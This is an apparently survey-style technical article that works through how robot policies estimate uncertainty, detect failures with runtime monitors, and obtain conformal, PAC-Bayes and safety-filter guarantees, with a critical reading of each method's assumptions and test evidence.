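For quantities such as distance, a robot can state an interval instead. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval, so 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. Coverage is also an average, and it ignores how wide the intervals are. It may not hold for the action the robot takes. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) calibrates an upper bound on how far an action proposed by a generalist policy would stray from a human expert's. The bound holds for at least 90% of proposals under the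 calibration conditions. The robot generates ten proposals and picks the one with the lowest predicted deviation, which raised its success rate in simulation from 56% to 73%. The 90% guarantee doesn't extend to the chosen action, because picking the lowest prediction favours actions whose deviation the model underestimates.

Negative log-likelihood scores a whole distribution by how much probability it gave to the value that occurred. For an error $e$ and a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

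$$-\log p=\log\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

A lower negative log-likelihood is better, and confident errors raise it the most. For a Gaussian estimate, leaving out the constant term, an error of 3 cm scores 4.5 if the robot stated a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 1.6 if it stated 3 cm. The measure mixes accuracy with calibration, so an overconfident robot can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. A robot that states 0.5 cm when its errors are typically 1 cm averages 1.3, while a perfectly calibrated robot with typical errors of 3 cm averages 1.6.

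Filters that track position have their own test, called filter consistency. Engineers compute

$$\epsilon=e^{\top}P^{-1}e$$

where $e$ is the error in the state and $P$ is the covariance the filter states. If the filter is consistent, $\epsilon$ averages the number of quantities in the state, such as 3 for a position on the floor and a heading. A higher average means overconfidence. The test requires the true state, which usually means motion-capture cameras or a simulator. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the real variance of a two-number position is 1.9 times the stated one along a corridor and 0.1 times across it, $\epsilon$ still averages 2, as it should.

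### Ranking runs by risk

Studies of generalist policies mostly test an easier property, whether uncertainty is higher in the runs that fail. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as tasks ordered by uncertainty and by failure rate. Neither measure changes if every uncertainty score doubles, so a robot can do well on both even if the runs it gives a 15% chance of failure don't fail 15% of the time.

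A monitor also needs a threshold to raise alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure of those alarms when failures are rare. In 600 simulated runs that Lyu and colleagues collected with one policy, only 26 failed. Their best monitor had an accuracy of 93.4%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right in 95.7% of the runs. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50%.

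### Uncertainty estimates for generalist policies

Many current policies generate actions by flow matching, which, like a diffusion model, turns random noise into an action in small steps. A network gives the direction and speed of each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* introduces velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares these steps between separately fine-tuned networks. It rests on an identity for the KL divergence between the two action distributions:

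$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\Vert p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\big[\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\big]\,ds$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), and $u^1_s$ and $u^2_s$ are the two networks' velocities at the same partly denoised action $x_s$. The factor $s/(1-s)$ gives more weight to disagreements at larger $s$. The identity is exact for ideal velocity fields and approximate for trained networks.

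The first test used three policies and ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark. The paper uses "calibration" to mean the rank correlation between each task's uncertainty in the opening camera frames and its failure rate. VFD's correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, depending on the policy, and beat those of six other scores. With only ten tasks, 0.44 is weak evidence, because a random ordering would do as well about one time in ten in a single round of testing.

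A second test measured failure detection in simulation and on a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The alarm threshold came from 10 to 20 successful runs per task. Averaged over all settings, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72%, against 64% for the best alternative, which measures how unusual the robot's observations are. VFD raised no false alarm in 81% of successful runs, against 58% for the alternative. If these figures cover the same runs, VFD caught about 63% of failures and the alternative about 70%, so VFD's advantage was fewer false alarms. On the real arm, VFD reached 73% with two networks and 78% with four, but running four took 2.5 times as long as running the policy alone.

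Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* makes four copies of one network and adds small random changes to their weights. Each copy plans from the same observation and the same noise, and the variance between their plans is the measure of uncertainty. The study covers 6,000 simulated runs in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed or the objects looked different. It also covers 50 runs in which a real arm trained with a green cup had to pick up a black one.

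| Score | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between altered copies | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Entropy of sampled actions (ACE) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Novelty of internal features (RND) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.63 | 0.82 |

In simulation, the altered copies outperformed the variance of sampled actions under all 12 types of change, which supports the distinction between epistemic uncertainty and random output. But on the real arm, RND scored best, and it is a novelty detector that does not estimate uncertainty about the weights. The real-arm test had only 20 failures and 30 successes, so RND's lead in balanced accuracy (0.91 against 0.83) amounts to about five false alarms.

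The researchers chose how much the weights could vary using runs they had already labelled as successes or failures, whereas a proper Bayesian estimate would determine this from the training data. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3, the real arm's AUROC fell to 0.40, so failed runs tended to look safer than successful ones. An engineer with a new robot would therefore have to collect some failures before trusting the method.

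*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* needs only one unaltered network to estimate uncertainty. It applies the variance formula of a Gaussian process to the network's internal features, which gives a score near 1 when an observation resembles nothing in the training demonstrations. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, the score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as a two-network ensemble did, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's posture can indicate which input is unfamiliar.

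The paper also criticises the test for ranking whole tasks, which mainly measures whether a score separates tasks the training data covered from tasks it didn't. The VFD experiment's training data included three of its ten test tasks. A household robot more often needs a score that predicts which attempts at the same task will fail. The LIBERO tests measure this only weakly, because chance variation during a run hides much of the difference between starting positions.

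### Short spikes of uncertainty

A robot has to combine its uncertainty values from each moment into an alarm, however it computes them. Suppose that in a failed run of 300 steps, the uncertainty is 3 for the 30 steps in a row when the gripper misses a mug and 1 for the rest. The average is 1.2, so a successful run with a steady 1.3 looks riskier. If the robot instead averages over a moving window of 60 steps and keeps the highest result, the failed run scores 2 and the successful one still scores 1.3.

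Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, tested this with OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites of 500 simulated runs each, using half of the runs for tuning. Their raw signal is the entropy of the probabilities the network assigns to possible movements. It comes from one network, so it isn't an epistemic estimate. On the long tasks, the plain average had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance. The moving window raised it to 0.70. Giving more weight to moments when the arm reversed direction raised it to 0.74, and tuning the weight of each movement axis and the gripper raised it to 0.84. Settings tuned on a different suite reached 0.72.

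Using the single highest uncertainty value instead of a window did worse than the plain average, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. Windows of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds worked best on the long tasks, but that is slow for preventing a collision. Better ranking also didn't always produce more accurate alarms. On the suite that varies the object, the fully tuned score classified 69% of runs correctly, compared with about 68% for predicting success every time.

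### Monitors without Bayesian uncertainty

A monitor can also detect failures without estimating what the network doesn't know. SAFE trains a small classifier on a policy's internal features, using runs labelled as successes or failures. STAC, which Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks whether successive plans agree and needs only successful runs to set its threshold. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out 8 and then plan again, so the end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same moments. STAC samples many plans each time, measures the distance $\hat D$ between the two overlapping distributions, and adds up the distances:

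$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

$k$ is the number of actions carried out between plans, $j$ is the number of replans so far, and $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new plans for the moments that both cover. A high total means erratic behaviour, such as switching between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

STAC can't detect the failure when a robot smoothly puts a cup in the wrong place. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when a collision is imminent. The combined monitor, Sentinel, detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

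Those tests used diffusion policies, and STAC has done much worse with generalist policies. In the VFD experiments on a real arm, STAC and ACE had balanced accuracies between 43% and 54%, which is about chance. One possible reason is that a generalist policy in an unfamiliar scene can follow a consistent but wrong plan. Another is that researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with, and in nearly all these comparisons the new method scores best.

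A failure alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage. The altered-copies method raised its alarms 56% of the way through a failed run on average, but a robot may keep moving long after its mistake, so this figure doesn't show whether the alarms came in time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms raised by the time each failure began, as marked in video by a language model. Its dataset has 3,180 simulated and real runs. The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20%.

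| Monitor, on tasks absent from training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 39% to 48% | 26% |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 30% to 51% | 25% |
| STAC | 18% to 36% | not tested |

VLA-TuG resembles SAFE but learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake. Both gave useful early warning in simulation but were barely better than random alarms on the real robot. They did better on familiar real tasks, where VLA-TuG scored 48% and SAFE scored 45%.

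Lyu and colleagues use a simpler monitor, which measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those in successful runs. For tasks absent from training, its AUROC was 0.97 on the LIBERO suite that varies objects, but between 0.58 and 0.71 on the other three. A version of SAFE scored 0.93 on the object suite and between 0.51 and 0.68 on the others. Testing on only one suite can therefore greatly overstate a monitor's performance. On a real arm, the distance monitor reached 0.91 over 240 runs. In another test, near the edge of the arm's reach, all 20 attempts without the monitor triggered a protective stop. With the monitor, four attempts did, and the robot paused in time in the other 16. This is good evidence for this one kind of failure, which the researchers set up on purpose.

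None of these results shows that Bayesian uncertainty is generally better at detecting failures. VFD gave fewer false alarms than novelty detection, and RND beat the altered copies on hardware. Neither study included SAFE.

False alarms outnumber true ones when failures are rare, as with the person detector at the shelf. Suppose a monitor catches 63% of failures and raises false alarms in 19% of successful runs. If the robot fails in half its runs, 77% of the alarms are correct, but if it fails in 1 run in 100, only about 3% are. A household robot with that monitor would stop needlessly in almost one run in five, and its owner might well switch the monitor off.

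### Overconfidence

Uncertainty estimates tend to fail under distribution shift because they depend on the same training data as the robot's actions. Networks trained on the same demonstrations often compute similar functions, so all the networks in an ensemble can predict the same wrong action. VFD's networks are especially alike because each is a fine-tuned copy of one pre-trained model, so disagreement between them can't reveal an error they all retain from that model.

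Methods based on novelty have a related weakness. If training never required the network to distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, it may produce nearly the same internal features for both. A distance measure or Gaussian process on those features then can't detect the difference. Robots can also repeat memorised movements. In one simulated failure, an arm put a bowl down where the plate had stood in training, although the plate had moved. The altered copies disagreed in time on that occasion, but their AUROC was only 0.64 in another set of runs with moved objects, where the policy failed 79% of the time.

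Alarm thresholds also transfer poorly to new tasks. A common conformal method, which sets the threshold from past runs, met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments on new tasks. Their method sets targets for both false alarms and early detection, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both. It gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. When it did give a threshold, the false-alarm target held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of cases.

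Correlated sensor errors, like the repeated alarms from one reflection, cause overconfidence even in familiar places. If a robot averages $n$ readings, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

If a robot averages 100 distance readings, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average has a standard deviation of 1 cm when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, perhaps because dust on the lens affects every reading, the standard deviation of the average is 4.6 cm, but a robot that assumes independence will still report 1 cm. Taking 10,000 readings makes the mismatch worse, because the robot will then report 0.1 cm while the actual figure is about 4.5 cm. The consistency test would detect the mismatch, with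 $\epsilon$ averaging 21 instead of 1 in the 100-reading case, but only if the test conditions included the dust.

### Rare, large errors

Safety depends mostly on the tail of the error distribution, the rare errors that are far larger than usual. Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, found that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate about rare events. He compared the risk calculated from these models with their actual errors in predicting cars' movements in recorded highway traffic. On artificial data, assuming a normal distribution also gave significant errors when the data came from a different distribution.

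The trouble is that two distributions can look alike in ordinary cases and differ enormously in the tail. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. Scaled to a variance of 1, its density and its probability beyond $c$ standard deviations on one side are

$$p(u)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+u^2)^2},\qquad P(u>c)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\Big(\arctan c+\frac{c}{1+c^2}\Big)$$

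The normal density instead shrinks in proportion to $e^{-u^2/2}$, which falls much faster.

| Standard deviations | Normal, one side | Student's t, one side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 5 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 1.6 in 1,000 | about 5,600 |

Suppose a robot arm passes 10 cm from a person's hand, and the standard deviation of its position is 2 cm. The arm would have to be off by 5 standard deviations to touch the hand. At 100 passes a day, the normal distribution predicts one contact in about 95 years. If the errors follow the t distribution instead, there will be a contact about every six days.

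The usual measures can easily miss this. An interval of ±2 standard deviations covers 95.4% of cases under the normal distribution and 95.9% under the t distribution, so a coverage test at that level would pass the wrong model. Under the t distribution, even 1,000 trials have a one in five chance of containing no error beyond 5 standard deviations in the dangerous direction.

Robot errors often have heavy tails because conditions vary. For example, a robot whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm on dry floors and 5 cm on wet ones has a heavy-tailed error distribution overall. If the robot can detect which floor it is on, it can report the right standard deviation for that floor. Otherwise, a single normal distribution fitted to all the data will underestimate how likely the largest errors are.

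A wider margin isn't always practical. To bring the risk under the t distribution down to 3 in 10 million, the arm would have to stay about 90 standard deviations, or 1.8 metres, from the hand. More data helps, but slowly. Cheng found a regular relationship between the amount of driving data and the smallest risk a model could estimate accurately, and used it to project how much data would be needed for even smaller risks.

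He proposes modelling each driver as having loose responsibilities, learned from data, instead of treating people's behaviour as purely random. The robot then plans on the assumption that others will mostly meet these responsibilities. This assumption is more plausible on a highway, where drivers signal and follow rules, than in a kitchen with a toddler.

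## Mathematical guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

Calibration tests cover cases engineers have already tried, and a theorem can extend the results to new cases if its assumptions hold there too. Robotics researchers rely on three main families of theorem. Conformal prediction bounds how often a robot's error will exceed a threshold. PAC-Bayes theorems bound how often a learned policy will fail in new surroundings. Safety-filter proofs show that a robot will stay inside a set of safe states.

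### A threshold from 99 runs

Suppose a robot predicts where a person will walk over the next few seconds, and its engineers want a distance that the prediction error will exceed in at most 10% of runs. They record 99 runs and score each by its largest error. If the next run is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the 90th smallest recorded score, which the engineers use as the distance.

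For $N$ runs and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score $s_{(k)}$, and the guarantee is

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad P\big(s_{N+1}\le s_{(k)}\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so it holds even with heavy tails, which can invalidate a model that assumes normally distributed errors. But low error rates require many runs, at least 9 for a 10% rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. With fewer runs, the formula requires a score larger than any recorded.

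If the threshold is 60 cm, the planner can keep the robot at least 60 cm, plus its usual margin, from every point on the person's predicted path. The robot then avoids the person in at least 90% of runs, which is a weak guarantee for a machine that works near people all day.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. About one set in 17 gives a threshold with an error rate above 15%. To be 95% confident that their own threshold's error rate is at most 10%, the engineers would have to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

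The guarantee also does not cover any particular case. Like a good calibration score, it can hold even when all the errors fall in one kind of situation, such as a hospital robot's trips through a crowded waiting room. Engineers can calibrate separately for crowded trips, but only if they know that crowds matter and have recorded enough of those trips.

### Asking for help

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the plausible ones. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the table, the robot should ask which bowl to use.

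To set the cut-off, the engineers collect example situations and label the correct step in each. The score is one minus the probability that the language model gave to that step. With a threshold $q$ from the scores, the robot keeps the options

$$C(x)=\{\,y:\ \hat p(y\mid x)\ge 1-q\,\}$$

where $x$ is the situation and $\hat p$ the language model's probability. If $q$ is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. It would ask if the model gave the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 30%, but not if it gave them 90% and 6%.

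This works even if the language model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor model makes the robot ask more questions, but the set still contains the correct step at the guaranteed rate. The robot does the right thing only if the person also answers correctly and the robot carries out the step without mishap.

The guarantee is weaker for the actions a robot takes without asking for help. Suppose the correct step is missing from the set in 10 situations out of 100, and the robot asks for help in 60. The 90% guarantee still holds if all 10 errors occur in the 40 situations where the robot acts alone, but a quarter of its unaided actions are then wrong.

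### When runs are not exchangeable

Time steps within a run aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and a run with a sticky joint can produce a thousand bad scores in a row. Ten runs of 1,000 steps therefore can't be treated as 10,000 separate cases, although that would make calibration data much easier to collect.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. A network trained on good runs predicts the robot's next camera images and joint positions, and the monitor uses the uncertainty of those predictions as a warning sign. To avoid assuming that the steps within a run are exchangeable, the method smooths the uncertainty over 50 steps and keeps only the highest value from each run. It still assumes that whole runs are exchangeable,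 and ten runs count as only ten cases, however long they last.

The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures, because the threshold comes only from good runs. Ward and colleagues also average the thresholds from 32 random splits of their data, which makes the result steadier, but the standard proof covers a threshold from a single split. They acknowledge that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior can break the guarantee over a long deployment.

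Changing conditions need a different fix. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the robot can observe a quantity that captures the change, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate artificial movements of people and vehicles for any value of that quantity. The robot observes the current density, generates matching data, and calibrates on it. Because generated data differ from real data, the method also adds a margin based on an upper limit on that difference.

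One such limit lets a small share of cases differ from the generated data in any way, and caps how much larger the score can be in the rest. For example, if the share is up to 3% and the cap is 20 cm, then with 99 generated runs and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 93rd smallest score plus 20 cm. Rahaman and colleagues found that their planner stayed safe at the intended rate under several kinds of shift in a crowd simulator, while a planner with a fixed threshold had more violations.

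The weak point is the limit on how far the generator can be from reality. Generating a million runs instead of 99 makes the threshold more precise but doesn't measure that distance. To measure it in new conditions, engineers need real data from those conditions, which they lacked in the first place. If pedestrians behave differently because of ice on the pavement, observing traffic density won't help.

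### When the robot changes people's behaviour

A robot can also break exchangeability by using its own threshold. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians move around a slow, cautious car. The pedestrians keep close to their predicted paths, so the engineers let the car drive faster and closer to people. Pedestrians then react differently because the car drives differently, and the old data no longer describe their behavior.

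Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by changing the plan in small rounds. In round $j$, the car follows plan $\pi_j$, and new data give a threshold $q_j$. The radius to keep clear around each predicted path in the next round is

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

where $\beta$ limits how far other people's paths can shift for a given change in the car's control inputs. A bigger change of plan therefore requires a bigger margin. The next plan itself depends on $r_{j+1}$, so the two have to be solved together. If the planner responds smoothly to changes in the radius, and the new threshold is no larger than the old radius, a safe choice is

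$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

with $\kappa$ measuring how strongly a change in the radius feeds back through the plan into people's behaviour. In a simulation with six drones, the controlled drone began with a radius of 8 m. The first data gave a threshold of about 1.31 m, but with $\kappa=0.6$ the method shrank the radius only to 3.82 m. It reached about 1 m after five updates.

A simulated street with one car and one pedestrian showed why this caution is needed. The target was to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths inside the predicted region. When the researchers recalibrated each round, the share stayed at the target with the extra margin but fell to nearly zero in the early rounds without it. The drone test is much weaker evidence for the method, because every version avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they hardly reacted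 to the changes.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a known safe starting radius and a limit on how sharply people react, rather than exchangeability between rounds. The limit is doubtful for someone deciding whether to cross the road, since a slightly slower car can lead them to step out instead of standing still. The proof that the radius settles also requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drones, although their radius did settle. The guarantee has 95% confidence for each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the allowed 5% errors add up to 100%, so the theorem doesn't ensure that all 20 thresholds are valid.

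### PAC-Bayes bounds

Conformal prediction adds a threshold to a finished system, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound can guide the training of the robot's policy. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Engineers train the robot in $N$ environments, such as obstacle courses, and want to know how well it will perform in new ones. They choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies rather than a single policy, and the robot draws a policy from $P$ for each new environment.

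Let $\hat C(P)$ be the average cost in the training environments and $C(P)$ the average cost in new ones, where cost lies between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise). Before looking at the training environments, the engineers fix another distribution over policies, the prior $P_0$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C(P)\ \le\ \hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

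The bound holds for every $P$ at once, so the engineers may choose $P$ after seeing the results. The KL term loosens the bound as $P$ moves further from the prior. Without this term, the engineers could pick a policy that happened to suit the training courses and claim it would do equally well elsewhere.

The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a bad prior makes it looser. In Bayes' rule, a bad prior gives a wrong belief. The table shows how the prior affects the bound for a policy that fails in 10% of its training environments, with $\delta=1\%$.

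| Training environments | KL distance from the prior | Guaranteed success in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 83.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 86.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 82.6% |

Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, applied the method to a simulated drone that flies through obstacles using an onboard camera. They trained a prior on one set of environments, then used another set to choose the final distribution and calculate the bound. In new simulated obstacle fields, the drone did better than its guarantee. This should nearly always happen when a bound is valid, because the bound includes an allowance for an unrepresentative training sample. The comparison supports the calculation, but it doesn't test whether real obstacle fields resemble simulated ones, because the training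 and test environments came from the same simulator.

The theorem assumes that the training environments are independent draws from the distribution the robot will meet in use. A thousand runs in one flat therefore count as one environment if the claim is about flats in general. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 with this inequality would take about 6.6 million training environments without a collision, even if the robot's policy never moved from the prior. A version of the inequality that is tighter when failures are rare would take about 10,000.

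### Safe sets and barriers

The proof behind a safety filter concerns the robot's state at every moment, not an average over runs. Engineers describe the safe set with a function $h$, so that a state $x$ is safe if $h(x)\ge 0$. For a robot near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall minus a margin. The filter allows an action $u$ only if it satisfies the barrier condition

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

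Here $f(x)$ is how the state changes without action, $g(x)u$ is the effect of the action, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition makes the robot approach the boundary more slowly as it gets closer. With $\alpha=0.25$ per second, a robot 4 m from the boundary may approach at up to 1 m/s, and one 40 cm away at up to 10 cm/s. At the boundary the condition allows no further approach, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

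An error in any of the three inputs can make this conclusion false in practice. If the motion model leaves out a slope, the robot may keep rolling after a command to stop. If a sensor places the wall 20 cm too far away, the robot can end up 20 cm past the boundary. If $h$ describes only walls, the robot can satisfy the condition at every moment while driving down a staircase.

### Checking the model in flight

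In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) represent everything the motion model leaves out, such as wind, as a disturbance $d(x)$ that depends on the robot's state. A Gaussian process estimates this disturbance from flight data and gives a range of likely values at each state. For 95% probability, the range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean.

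Reachability analysis then computes the safe set as a game. The controller tries to stay away from failure, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance within the range. The value $V(x)$ is the closest the robot comes to failure if both play perfectly, with negative values meaning that it fails. The robot follows the rule

$$u=\begin{cases}\text{learned action}&\text{if } V(x)>0 \text{ and } \lambda(x)>\lambda_0\\ \text{safe action}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

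where $\lambda(x)$ is the probability, given the latest measurements, that the disturbance at the robot's current state lies within the range. The first condition is the usual safety filter. The second makes the robot retreat when measurements suggest that the model behind the filter is wrong.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the range holds everywhere on one closed boundary between the robot and failure, even if it is wrong elsewhere. The boundary is a set of states with equal $V$. But 95% confidence at each point implies much less confidence in the whole boundary. If errors at 25 points are independent, the chance that all the ranges hold is only 28%. Computing the joint probability was too slow in flight, so the drone checked only its current state. That check provides a local guarantee that, with probability at least $\lambda(x)$, the safe action won't reduce the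 safety value at that moment.

The researchers tested the filter on small drones that learned to follow a changing target height. In one flight, the learning controller started untrained, and the drone went into free fall. The filter applied full thrust before the drone reached the floor and kept intervening until the controller could roughly follow the target, about a minute into the flight. In another flight, the drone computed a new safe set from only ten seconds of data. The set was too permissive near the floor, but the Bayesian check lowered the drone's confidence and kept it higher until it had better data.

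The clearest comparison used a fan on the ground, which the team switched on mid-flight. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the Bayesian check, but with the check it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. This is good evidence that the check can help, though from very few flights. It doesn't demonstrate the theorem, which assumes that the disturbance depends only on the drone's state, because here the disturbance also depended on whether the fan was on. The airflow also grew stronger towards the floor, which gave the drone some warning that a sudden gust might not.

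The sensing and the hazard description were both close to ideal. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone, and its safe set accounted only for the floor and the ceiling, so a person walking underneath would not have changed $V$.

### Filters that learn about people

A safety filter that prepares for the worst any person might do often leaves a robot with no permitted way forward. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a filter that prepares for fewer possibilities as the robot learns about the person in front of it. The robot assigns a probability to each kind of person it might be facing, such as a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the probability of one kind drops below a threshold, such as 20%, the filter stops preparing for movements that only that kind of person could make.

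The safe set now includes the robot's belief as well as everyone's position. In 1,000 simulated encounters between a car and a person trained to cause collisions, the belief-based filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it complete its task in 99.8%. For a filter without beliefs, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

The original proof for this filter assumes that the robot never rules out the movement the person actually makes, and that the filter's value function is exact. Neither assumption holds in practice. The simulated opponent learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's belief uncertain. Hu therefore uses conformal prediction to certify the filter as built, including its errors. In 20,000 simulated runs, the filter had 438 failures, which certifies a safety rate of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence.

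Wrong inference caused many of the unsafe runs. The car ruled out the person's true movement in 475 runs, and 338 of those ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Hu trained a separate network to recognise starting situations where the inference was likely to fail, and certified the filter only for the rest. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000, giving a certified safety rate of 99.21%. Inference was wrong in 101 of those 107 failures.

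Part of this gain comes from narrowing the claim to exclude the nearly 5% of starting situations that the screening network rejected. In those situations, the car has to hand control to the driver or switch to a more cautious filter. A full safety claim has to cover what happens then.

The certificate also covers only this simulated opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to be no more dangerous, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. A child who runs back for a dropped toy may not move like any of the listed kinds of person, and a badly tracked position can produce a wrong belief about an ordinary pedestrian. The method also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters. This assumption fails when pedestrians react to a bolder car.

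### Shields that relax as knowledge grows

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise guarantees based on Gaussian processes because their assumptions are hard to validate. In their method, an expert writes down the equations of motion with some quantities left unknown, and proves that a rule, called a shield, is safe for every value within stated bounds. As the machine takes measurements, it tightens the bounds, and the shield permits more actions.

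Their main example is a train that must not pass a point $e$. In simplified form, the shield allows the train to accelerate only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}\ \le\ e$$

Here $x$ is the train's position, $v$ its speed, $A$ its acceleration, $T$ the time until the next control decision and $b$ its guaranteed braking. The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for one more interval and then braked. A train moving at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s², with a controller that decides once a second, needs 462 m if its guaranteed braking is only 0.5 m/s². Once measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s², it needs 296 m.

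The expert has to prove that the rule keeps the train safe, that it always leaves at least one permitted action, and that each method of updating a bound is sound. A proof assistant, software for building and checking formal proofs, can verify these steps. The statistical part has a limit on its total failure probability, say one in a million, and each new bound uses up some of it.

Averaging measurements tightens the bounds. If each reading of the train's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², a bound that fails one time in ten million needs a margin of 0.52 m/s² with one reading and 0.052 m/s² with 100. These figures assume independent, normally distributed noise. If the errors were correlated, like those from dust on a lens, the margin for 100 readings would be too narrow and the shield would rely too heavily on the brakes.

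Feng and colleagues also guard against cherry-picking. The software may choose readings based on when and where the machine took them, but not on their values, and it may not reuse a reading in a later control cycle. These restrictions matter because if each of ten bounds has a 1% chance of being false, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is false, and a program that always kept the most favourable bound would tend to pick a false one.

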